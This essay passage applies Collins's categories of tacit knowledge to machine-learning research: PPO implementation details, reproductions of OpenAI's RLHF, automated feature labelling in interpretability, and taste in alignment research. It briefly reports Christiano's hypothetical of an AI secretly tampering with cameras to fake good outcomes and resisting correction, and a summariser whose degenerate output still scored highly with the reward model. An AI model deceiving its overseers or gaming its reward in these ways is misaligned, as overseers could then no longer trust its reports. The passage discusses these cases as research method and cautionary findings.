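"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" lists nine additions in OpenAI's standard code for PPO that the original paper had barely described or left out. One divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, and another made the learning steps smaller as training went on, on some tasks. The TRPO code used for comparison lacked these additions, so the comparison could not show whether PPO did better because of its clipping or because of the additions.

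Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran each algorithm with and without the additions. They trained at least 80 agents for each of these average rewards:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRPO without the additions | 2,043 | 2,791 | 586 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,142 | 2,735 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 2,466 | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 2,513 | 3,292 | 806 |

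On the hopping task, switching from TRPO to PPO without the additions raised the reward by about 5 per cent, while giving TRPO the additions raised it by 21 per cent. On the humanoid task, TRPO with the additions beat PPO with them. On all three tasks, PPO with the additions but no clipping did better than PPO with clipping but no additions.

The comparison slightly favours TRPO and the unclipped PPO, because the researchers searched for the best combination of additions for those two but ran ordinary PPO with the standard set. The extra tuning may explain some of TRPO's lead on the humanoid task, but it cannot explain why PPO lost 15 to 17 per cent of its reward when they removed the additions.

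Anyone could have read the additions in OpenAI's public code, but their importance went unrecognized. As with the laser's top lead, a programmer who copied the code got the benefit without knowing what produced it. If the original programmers did not know either, interviewing them could not have revealed it, and somebody had to run experiments to find out.

Those experiments were also hard to run. To separate the effects of four additions, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with all 2⁴ = 16 combinations, using five random starting points and a range of learning rates for each combination. They lacked the computing power to do the same for all nine additions, which would have meant 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

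### Rebuilding OpenAI's systems

Researchers who try to reproduce a system from its papers and code often discover what the original team left out. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) did this for OpenAI's first paper on RLHF, from 2019. OpenAI had released the code, but it ran only with a very particular set of old software. Some of the original data was no longer usable, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets. They also think they found a bug in how the code shuffled the data.

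One difference was the software toolkit. OpenAI had written its code in TensorFlow, and the new version used PyTorch, which most open-source developers now prefer. Both provide Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which show which way to change each weight and how strongly. Adam divides each adjustment by a measure of recent gradients plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two toolkits add the constant at different points in the calculation. On the first step, with the usual settings, this makes the constant effectively about 32 times as large in TensorFlow as in PyTorch. If a gradient is about as small as the constant, PyTorch then changes the weight by sixteen times as much. Huang, Liu and Von Werra found that PyTorch's version led to aggressive updates early in training. OpenAI's team had no reason to mention this in 2019, because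 the difference appears only when somebody changes toolkits.

To check their work, they plotted the model's reward during training and laid the curve over OpenAI's. The two were nearly identical on tasks such as writing in a positive tone. These curves come close to ostensive knowledge, because a newcomer can see at a glance how quickly the reward should climb and how much it may fluctuate, which would be tedious to describe. Collins admits that ostensive knowledge fits awkwardly in his category, since a picture or an object is itself a kind of record.

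A good reward curve doesn't show that training has worked, either. When the same researchers trained a model to summarise, the reward went up but the model did not behave as OpenAI had reported. Asked to summarise a family quarrel over a pregnancy, it wrote "We're dating now" again and again, and the reward model scored this 2.09. The researchers could tell something had gone wrong only by reading the output.

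Huang and colleagues then rebuilt the 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts and listed 25 details of how they did it. In several places they had to guess what OpenAI had done. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had reported a million rounds of practice in the last step, each starting from a post, but there were only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made an "educated guess" that the program had gone through the same posts about 8.6 times, in a new order each time. OpenAI's team probably thought this too obvious to mention, which would make it a case of mismatched saliences.

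The reward model's starting weights may be another. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they drew the weights at random from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), a bell curve centred on zero, where d is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues call this a minor typo, because the code has N(0, 1/√(d + 1)). But some writers use the second number for the variance and others use it for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Huang and his co-authors used the standard deviation in their earlier blog post. If Stiennon and colleagues meant the variance, the two expressions describe the same curve and there was no typo. A newcomer who had only the paper and took the number as the standard deviation would start with weights 45 times too small in a network 2,048 units wide.

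A more damaging mistake is the common shortcut of using the model's end-of-text marker as padding. Programs add padding to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Training ignores the padding, so the model doesn't learn to produce the marker and often keeps writing after the summary should have ended. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own marker, and their final models learned to stop. The instruction to use a separate marker is easy to write once someone has connected the shortcut with the rambling.

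They also had to decide where in a text to read the reward model's score. The 2020 system read it at the end-of-text marker. For OpenAI's newer systems, they cite a recorded talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, mentioned a special marker for the reward. OpenAI had not published its full recipe, but its staff sometimes described parts of it in public.

The rebuilt system worked, at least when GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged its summaries in place of human readers. Huang and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, running each size four times with different random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best of the largest models to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

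Two runs of the smallest model failed, although they used the same code and settings as the others. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, giving penalties of roughly 2.5 and 4.3, but their total reward was still higher than that of the successful runs. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers read the summaries, they found whole sentences with no spaces between the words. The team published the failed runs along with the good ones, which helps because anyone who has seen one of these failures will recognise the next.

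A newcomer still can't tell from the list which of the 25 details she needs. The team tested one of them, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within each batch, by training with and without it. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 judged them worse. For most of the other details, the team gave a reason but no such test, so some may be unnecessary even though the full set works.

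### Why people leave it unwritten

Testing every detail would be expensive. Huang, Liu and Von Werra's attempt at summarising took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour to rent, so one run cost nearly $3,000. AI agents that can write and run experiments may reduce the labour, but the computing would still cost money. Interviewing experts is slow. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post on Collins's book, says that specialists in expertise often need weeks or months to draw out what somebody knows, and that some experts are bad at teaching.

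Researchers probably also leave these details out because they get little credit for writing them down. A researcher is much more likely to build a reputation with a new algorithm than with a paragraph on padding markers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, gives some credit for this kind of writing through its track for blog posts. Huang, Liu and Von Werra presented theirs there as a poster.

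Publishing code takes less work than explaining it. The code contains everything a computer needs to run it, but people find it harder to use. In *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Ben Bales described reinforcement learning as a field with "a billion tricks floating around", many of them hidden in code that nobody has fully explained. In Collins's terms, the programmers have mechanized these tricks but not elaborated them.

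There may also be more than one version of the code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), another post on the ICLR blog track, had to trace the history of OpenAI's official PPO code to define what reproducing it would mean. OpenAI had reorganised the code several times in ways that could change the results, so a reader could follow the official code exactly and still not get the numbers in the original paper.

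Collins argues that people will never write down all relational knowledge, and he gives a reason for each kind. Eliminating concealed knowledge would require everyone to stop keeping secrets. Eliminating mismatched saliences would require every writer to know what is in every reader's head, which he thinks is possible only in very small groups such as married couples, platoons and sports teams. And nobody could recognise everything that matters in an experiment without first completing science. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how scientists first work out new ideas mostly by talking within closed groups of experts, so new research keeps adding to what is unwritten.

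Post-training has already moved on in this way. By 2024 many developers were using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model or PPO. A developer who uses DPO no longer needs to know where to read the reward model's score. But Huang and colleagues found that DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting people's choices on new pairs of summaries, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suspected several causes, including that DPO learns from every word of a summary while a reward model learns only from the score at the end, but they did not know which was responsible.

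## Does research done on computers involve somatic tacit knowledge?

Collins counts two situations as somatic tacit knowledge. In the first, people could write out the instructions but could not follow them fast enough, as with the formula for balancing a bicycle. In the second, people can do something only because of what their bodies are made of. The Glasgow physicists whose skin grease happened to suit the sapphire crystal are an almost literal example.

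AI researchers' hands touch little except a keyboard, and Collins used typing to show how little a manual skill can matter. In passages that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, he accepts that practised typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned as beginners. He regards this as a fact about how people work, with no bearing on the knowledge itself. The same is true of research code. A training script that someone pecked out with two fingers is the same file as one that a fast typist produced, and the computer runs both in the same way. In Glasgow the experimenter's touch could spoil a measurement, but slow typing only costs a programmer time, and less of it now that AI systems write much of the code. (Some writers stretch "somatic" to cover what a programmer or an AI agent learns by running code and seeing what breaks, which need not involve a body at all.)

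Collins counts the brain as part of the body, though, so researchers' eyes have a better claim than their fingers.

### The trained eye

An experienced researcher can often see that something is wrong before she can say what. She may feel that a loss curve, which plots how badly a model predicts its training text as training goes on, has the wrong shape. She may find a transcript of a model's answers odd, although every sentence in it is acceptable. She may also see that a dozen components inside a model belong together. This resembles Polanyi's example of picking out a familiar face. His example of reading X-ray pictures is closer, since medical students have to learn to see what the radiologist sees.

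But some of these impressions turn out to have reasons that anyone could write down. Suppose a researcher glances at a new run and says that the loss starts too high. An untrained model that chooses among V possible tokens (words or pieces of words) should give each a probability of about 1/V, so its loss should start near

−ln(1/V) = ln V.

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and gives each one equal probability, its loss is about 10.8, so an untrained model should start near there. If the loss curve starts at 15, the model is giving high probability to wrong tokens before any training, which suggests a mistake in the set-up. A beginner who knows this can catch the fault without any feel for curves. Likewise, Huang and colleagues had to read their failed summaries to discover that whole sentences had no spaces, but a short program that measures word length would find the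 next such failure.

These examples show that knowledge can look like trained perception and still be relational. They don't show that all trained perception is relational, because somebody had to notice each fault before anyone could write a rule for it, and an expert may notice a fault that is on nobody's list. Interpretability is a useful case to consider next because researchers there have tried to get a machine to do the looking.

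### How researchers read a model's features

A language model contains units called neurons, and a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers describe how they get around this by training a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Roughly speaking, it approximates the output of each layer of neurons as

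output ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the current token, and it is zero for nearly all features. The vector dᵢ is the fixed pattern of numbers that the feature adds when it is active.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features come without names. To label one, a researcher reads passages on which it is active, works out what they have in common and writes something like "Texas". The labels are rough. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in the state, which is irrelevant to some prompts but may matter a great deal in others. The labeller therefore has to see what the passages have in common and judge which parts of it matter for the prompt being studied.

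The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to an answer and how they influenced one another. For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After removing the features that contributed little, the researchers grouped the rest by hand into "supernodes", such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The simplified graph suggested that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects of such changes, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

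Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that when the method works, the key mechanisms can stand out "to a trained eye" in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. They warn that their software for exploring the graphs takes some time to master. The remark about the trained eye is the toolmakers' own impression of the successful cases, but it describes the kind of perception Polanyi had in mind.

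### Can a machine do the reading?

In Collins's terms, researchers began trying to mechanize this reading in 2023, when Bills and colleagues used language models to explain individual neurons. Paulo and colleagues later adapted the method to features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a typical version. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the 40 passages on which a feature was most active and wrote an explanation. To score the explanation, a language model used it to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of them did. Labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50, or nine cents each. The method also scales to thousands of features. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 16,299 of the 16,384 features in one set, and the rest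 were active too rarely to supply enough examples.

To get good labels from a model, researchers have had to tell it how to read the examples. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks the words on which a feature was active. It tells the model to read the preceding words too, because they often show what the feature is detecting, and to ignore the marker that ends a text. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to patients' records, gives the model 20 records that activate a feature strongly and 20 that activate it barely or not at all. Without the second group, the model might describe what is common to all patients. An experienced labeller could give a new colleague the same advice in a minute, so this part of the labeller's skill was relational tacit knowledge.

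There are few direct comparisons with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports one in which 16 people and Gemma, a Google model, explained two features of an image model and then predicted how active each would be on further images. Gemma scored higher than the average person, even though it was given only captions. Most of the participants correctly identified the concepts, "branches" and "water", but found the predictions harder. Seven participants did better than Gemma at recognising the trivial cases where the feature was inactive. Two features are too few to show that machines interpret features better than people in general.

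Human labels are also a low standard to match. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand after seeing when each was active. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 were distinct. The annotators labelled 101 features "plural nouns". For 70 features they added a qualifying note, so in at least those cases they had noticed more than the label recorded and could put it into words.

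### Grouping by machine

Grouping features into supernodes requires more judgement than labelling them, but by 2026 researchers had automated this too. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to sort the features in a graph using written descriptions of them. This cost about 5 to 60 cents a graph, whereas a researcher would take one or two hours. They tested the results on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out which of ten features belonged to the group, and then which five of ten passages activated it.

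| Who grouped the features | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's lead on the first test probably overstates its skill. It sorted the features by their descriptions alone, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group are similar. A person might sensibly group two features with different descriptions because they have the same function in the graph, but would score lower for doing so. The second test avoids some of this problem, and people and GPT-5 mini did equally well on it.

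*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that Heap and colleagues found that features from an untrained model with random weights can get automated scores about as good as those from a trained one. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a label describes anything the model has learned. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

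Changing the features and seeing what the model does is more convincing. Birardi and Paulo did this with groups of features formed by fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes four or five more prompts with a similar structure, and the rules then sort each feature by the words on which it peaks. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", as if it detected the verb. On the other prompts it also responded to "as" and "the", and most strongly to a "the" just before "capital". Its label under the rules is therefore "Say (capital)", meaning that it pushes the model towards that word.

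They then took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the features for the right state and boosted those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 states when the rules had chosen the Texas features, for 38 when a person had, and for none when they were chosen at random. The difference of two is negligible, and only one graph with human annotations was available, so the comparison is weak evidence about graph readers in general. The person used only 21 features, while the rules used 458, which suggests that the person was better at finding the few that mattered.

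How well the rules worked depended on the subject. When Birardi and Paulo tried every pair of states, 73 per cent of the swaps succeeded. The figure was 78 per cent for book authors, but only 42 per cent for company founders and 19 per cent for painters. Random features never did better than 8 per cent.

### How much is somatic?

This work involves little somatic tacit knowledge, and much of what feels somatic is wrongly called that. A researcher who says that a mechanism pops out of a graph may never find good words for that experience, but on simple prompts a machine can now do the job without her. Similarly, computers play chess well by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without seeing the board as a grandmaster does. GPT-5 mini may also read a graph differently from a researcher, and nobody can work out its method from its weights. The fixed rules are better evidence that the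 skill can be written down, because a researcher can trace every grouping to a particular threshold. But Birardi and Paulo based their categories partly on the supernodes in earlier case studies, so people had to recognise some of the groups first.

Some of the trained eye probably comes only with practice. Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can explore features and graphs, offers a two-part video course on reading them. A newcomer could watch it, then practise alone by guessing what a group of features does, suppressing the group and checking the model's answer. If he improves in ways that no instruction would have given him, he has acquired somatic tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, much like a student's eye for a bad oil drop.

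Machines still read some graphs badly. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. Missing information explains this more simply than a limit that only a human brain can overcome. Their program did not give GPT-5 mini a feature's layer, the word it was active on or the other features it influenced. People use all of these, and often trace a graph backwards from the answer. Other researchers have begun to supply the missing information. *ADAG* (2026), for instance, groups neurons by what influences them and what they influence.

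Human limits do affect interpretability in another way. A model's weights are a complete set of instructions for producing its answers, but no person could carry them out by hand. Even the graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features in Birardi and Paulo's version. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs of little use until they built an interactive display. Researchers group features because people cannot take in a thousand at once. This limit of the human brain helps determine what counts as a good explanation, even when a machine writes it.

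Somebody also has to decide which explanations are worth having. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of a model completing sentences from Wikipedia. They had another model, GPT-5.4, pick out the ten most interesting by criteria they had written, then looked through the ten and found two of them interesting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Anyone can see the river features once they have labels, but to know that they are worth reporting, a researcher has to know that others in the field are looking for signs that models plan ahead, which she could not learn from the graph.

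## What do alignment researchers learn only by belonging to a community?

A researcher mostly learns what others in her field are looking for by working among them. Collins counts what she learns this way as collective tacit knowledge. His most direct evidence for it in a working science comes from asking physicists why they would not read a paper.

### The paper that nobody wanted to read

Towards the end of 2010, a physicist at an established university sent Collins an article he had published in the journal Progress in Physics. The physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, argued that LIGO, the American observatory for detecting gravitational waves, could never work. LIGO sends laser light through a vacuum along two long arms and measures tiny changes in their relative length. Clapham claimed that a wave would have an effect only if the light passed through a dielectric, an insulating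 material such as glass. If he was right, an international effort costing about a billion dollars was bound to fail. No detector had yet registered a wave.

Collins (2014), in *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, used Clapham's article to study how experts and outsiders judge claims from the fringe. He emailed it with a questionnaire to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and told them he wanted to know what they did when they came across papers like this, not whether the argument was valid. Ten replied, five of them very senior. None intended to study the article further, and only two would ask anyone else about it. They had no complaint about its presentation. One physicist in the field called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations that Clapham had mostly explained.

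In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* (2011), the working paper that preceded the article, Collins lists eight reasons for ignoring it. The table's right-hand column paraphrases what he thinks an outsider would lack.

| Ground for ignoring the article | What a reader needs in order to use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Training had directed physicists' attention elsewhere | The reading habits of the field |
| 2. The style seemed wrong | A feel for how mainstream papers sound |
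| 3. They had never heard of the journal | Knowing which journals a physicist ought to have heard of |
| 4. They had never heard of the author | The same for authors |
| 5. They had never come across this article or similar ones by him | The same for articles |
| 6. He had little record of accomplishment | A standard of accomplishment |
| 7. He and the journal relied on a small circle of authors | A sense of how much self-citation is too much |
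| 8. It was a typical attack on relativity, and that dispute was over | Knowing which disputes the field has closed |

The first ground comes from Collins's general understanding of how science works. The physicists supplied the other seven, according to Collins and Thorne.

Grounds 3 to 5 depend on knowing the field, although they look like facts that anybody could check. The gravitational-wave physicists could treat never having heard of the journal, the author or the article as evidence, because they knew that serious work on the subject would normally have reached them. Collins had not heard of them either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he did not know what he ought to have heard of. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious red flags.

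Collins describes ground 8 as a sell-by date. Physicists give an unorthodox idea "a run for its money", then stop answering it, usually without disproving it completely. One senior theorist said he had ignored papers like Clapham's since the mid-1990s, decades after most of his colleagues began ignoring them. Joseph Weber, whose rejected claims to have detected gravitational waves gave rise to the field, twice got other physicists to refute his later ideas formally, but they ignored a paper he published in 1996.

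Collins says that nearly all these grounds are tacit, but physicists could write some of them down, which makes that part of their knowledge relational. One wrote that "the markers of 'crankness' are all over this paper", and when Collins asked what they were, he named features that others had mentioned too, such as the many self-citations. The two who knew the journal explained in a sentence that it prints papers that cannot get past ordinary review. Collins thinks that telling outsiders the criteria would help them judge what they find on the internet.

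The criteria are harder to apply than to state. One respondent pointed out that Clapham cited himself about as often as Collins does. Collins and Thorne imagine an index of self-citation but do not know where to set the limit. Lists of doubtful journals also go out of date. One drawn up in 2004 would have missed Progress in Physics, which began in 2005. Whoever kept the list current would have to stay in touch with other physicists, which is the strongest reason for calling the knowledge collective.

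### Research taste

Deciding what to ignore is part of what researchers call taste. In his advice for newcomers, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is the most familiar example. Nanda also includes noticing which odd result deserves a second look, designing an experiment that will separate two explanations, and finding the one claim in a mess of results that other people need to hear.

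Nanda divides research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is the knowledge a researcher reasons with, which in interpretability includes how a language model is built and what each technique can show. The third part is knowing which of the field's questions are open, what people have already tried, and what would count as new. The last is conviction, which keeps a researcher going after setbacks. He warns that people usually acquire conviction long before their intuitions are correct.

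Nanda thinks taste is learned rather than innate, but is among the hardest research skills to learn. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network with too little training data. A researcher may find out within days whether she designed an experiment well, but it can take months or years to find out whether the project was worth starting. Over three years, she might learn from hundreds of experiments but only four or five choices of project.

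Nanda therefore advises newcomers to learn from other people's experience. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, a student should predict the mentor's answer and reasons. If the mentor disagrees with the prediction, the student should find out why, then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor accepts the restatement. Nanda also suggests guessing a paper's results before reading them, although published papers are a biased sample because failures rarely appear.

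Most of the conceptual framework can be written down, and Nanda lists much of it. He mainly describes intuition as feelings. A good experimental design feels clean to him, while a bad one makes him uneasy, and he can think of many other explanations for the result. A newcomer can follow part of this as a rule, by listing rival explanations before running an experiment. But she can't learn from the rule which explanations to take seriously, and she may feel uneasy about the wrong experiments.

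A student who gets good at predicting a mentor's answers may have learned which experiments work, or only which ones the mentor likes. Experimental results would show which, but students rely on mentors because those results come slowly.

### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, has written one of the fullest accounts of how a theoretical researcher works. In *My research methodology* (2021), he says he is looking for an AI training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and thinking of a story in which it fails. The story only has to be plausible, so he can reject a method without building anything.

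In Christiano's first example, developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People score the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the actions that lead to high scores. In his story, the model comes to understand the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras, because a faked scene can look better than any real future.

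A later example, about a proposal to search only for models of the world that a person can understand, shows more of his judgement. As an objection, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, which people could not follow. He noticed that this was impossible, because the simulated world would include the computer running the simulation. He changed the story so that the AI used a simpler model that was still alien to people, and decided that this could happen. A reader can follow each step, but the post contains no rule for deciding whether such a contradiction is a detail to repair or a reason to drop the objection.

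Christiano calls his problem statement "incredibly imprecise". He doesn't define what counts as a plausible story, or say which facts about the world a training method may rely on. He compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions. He thinks theorists learn to tell vague stories well by repeatedly making them precise. A person could do much of this practice alone.

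Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knows when a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new method. Shah recalled that people had already objected around 2016 to iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for using AI assistants to help people supervise a stronger AI, and asked what had changed since then. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. But he had been able to tell a failure story about iterated amplification that met this standard nearly all along, so the rule doesn't explain when he moved on. He spent the rest of his answer recounting workshops, worked examples and conversations with colleagues. Points that now seemed "super obvious" to him had been unclear at the time.

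Ben Pace, an editor at the online forum LessWrong, praised the post for making clear which parts of Christiano's work are technical and which are judgement calls. He said the judgement calls include deciding when a failure story is plausible, when an algorithm is precise enough, and when a method is doomed.

Some of what looks like a community's private understanding is easier to explain to outsiders. Christiano first called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way for an AI to fail. A commenter objected that they both considered it the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that a newcomer would take "strange" to mean unlikely. Christiano replied that he would also call it strange if unzipping a file made his computer send all his keystrokes to a stranger. He explained that this can easily happen if nobody guards against it, but well-written software should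 prevent it. He then rewrote the sentence. A few lines of text were enough to fix what Collins would call a mismatch of saliences.

### When has a model lost the problem?

Christiano can test his stories against a specific training method, whereas researchers in agent foundations are often still trying to work out what the problem is.

The best-known statement of their problems is *Embedded Agency* (2018) by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI. It contrasts an agent playing a video game from outside with an agent inside its own world. The second agent is smaller than the world it has to model and has no fixed boundary where information comes in and actions go out. It can think about and change itself, and its parts might work against one another.

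One of their problems is about an agent that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent knows its own program and that of its surroundings, and it decides by searching for proofs. Let A be the note it takes and U the money it ends up with. If it can prove that taking the five pays more than taking the ten, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider the statement

P: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

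P looks absurd, because anyone who takes the ten gets $10. But suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the five, so "A = 10" would be false. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so both halves of P would be true. The agent can carry out this argument in its proof system, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, any such system that proves this can also prove P. So, given enough time to search, the agent proves P and takes the five.

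A newcomer might suggest hiding the agent's own program from it. This blocks the proof, but the agent can no longer reason about itself, which was one of the features that made it an embedded agent. Her model no longer represents the original problem, and she could work that out from the written problem statement alone.

Suppose she instead makes the agent choose at random one time in a thousand, so that it can never prove it won't take the ten. This agent still knows its own program. But it learns what happens when it takes the ten by accident, which may differ from what would happen if it took it on purpose. It is less clear whether she has made progress on the original problem or switched to a different one. A problem statement can discuss foreseeable fixes, but no one can foresee every model that a reader will propose.

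Demski and Garrabrant also say they don't expect future AI systems to fail in exactly these ways. They see the puzzles as signs that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong. A newcomer could therefore build a model in which the agent takes the ten without resolving the underlying confusion. To tell whether she has resolved it, she needs a sense of what the confusion is, and she would usually check that sense by showing her model to people who have worked on the problem.

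There is little evidence about how much of this judgement a reader can get from the text. Pace wrote that after reading *Embedded Agency* he felt he could think productively about MIRI's main problems by himself. That is encouraging, but he was reporting a feeling, and he already knew the community well. In 2019 Demski posted the *Alignment Research Field Guide* for local groups that wanted to work on these problems. It includes advice on running meetings as well as doing research, which suggests MIRI expected people to develop their judgement partly by talking to each other.

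### Rival standards

Alignment researchers, unlike physicists who study gravitational waves, have no broad agreement about what to ignore. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most of them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

John Wentworth, a theorist, explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about things people cannot check. She realises that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not debate is useful. Nanda advises beginners to pick projects with quick feedback because they will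 learn faster, but Wentworth would worry about what those projects teach them.

Wentworth assumes that most current work misses the hard problems, and he refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a PhD. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing one, so that their peers will encourage work on the hard problems. Separating them would make little sense unless researchers picked up their standards from their peers.

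The replies to Wentworth's post show how differently other researchers judge the same work. One commenter called his view of ELK and debate massively overconfident, because a theoretical objection about the worst case does not rule out a patchwork of methods that works well enough. Another said that agent foundations theorists lack reliable feedback on whether they are getting closer to something useful or just producing "cool math". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly criticizes Christiano's later theoretical work. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably be no different. A later reviewer thought Wentworth's post was mostly a complaint that the average researcher does not share his taste for physics-style research.

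A community's standards can also change without any new result. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI had once supported, wrote in another comment that the broad goals of agent foundations were essential to any serious attempt at alignment. But she said that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. If she is right, they were following a respected group's opinion of its own prospects. Physicists do something similar when they stop reading papers that their colleagues no longer respond to.

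The most useful exchange was between Wentworth and Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI. Gao agreed that much alignment work is of the streetlight kind, but he compared Wentworth to the older language researchers who insisted, some of them well into the GPT era, that neural networks were missing the true essence of language. Gao recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. Wentworth replied that the test was whether the work would still be relevant once somebody had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed as a result. Gao thought interpretability might pass, though it was too early to know. Wentworth agreed that interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

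Two researchers with different tastes agreed in writing on a test and on one case that might meet it. The camps also overlap. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model, but he considers research on debate vitally important. Researchers can't yet apply Wentworth's test with any certainty, because nobody knows what solving the rest of the problem will involve.

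### Is it knowledge before any result supports it?

In September 2015, LIGO detected a gravitational wave using light travelling through a vacuum, which showed that the ten physicists had been right to ignore Clapham five years earlier. Several had already mentioned evidence for their decision, either that experiments had repeatedly supported relativity or that the effects Clapham predicted would have shown up elsewhere. They were extending a judgement that had worked in many earlier cases.

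Alignment researchers can test some of their intuitions quickly. An interpretability researcher who expects suppressing a group of features to change a model's answer in a certain way can find out the same day whether she is right. Her sense of which experiments will work can therefore count as knowledge. Researchers have no track record for larger judgements, such as whether debate or agent foundations will help people control an AI far more capable than they are, because nobody has yet had to control one.

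The language researchers in Gao's example who dismissed neural networks had learned from teachers and colleagues what counts as real understanding of language, just as the physicists had learned what counts as serious physics. Both groups were confident. A newcomer could have joined either group and acquired its taste, but she could not have told from the way she acquired it which group was right.

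A member of a community knows what the other members will accept, and when she predicts this wrongly, they soon tell her. This doesn't mean the community is right about AI, which only results can show. If theorists think a line of work is essential and experimenters think it is useless, at most one group is right. Collins avoids the question of who is right in the physics case by not judging the physics. He recommends that policymakers follow the expert community on technical matters, but that is hard when the experts form several communities that disagree about what progress is.

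### Turner's objection

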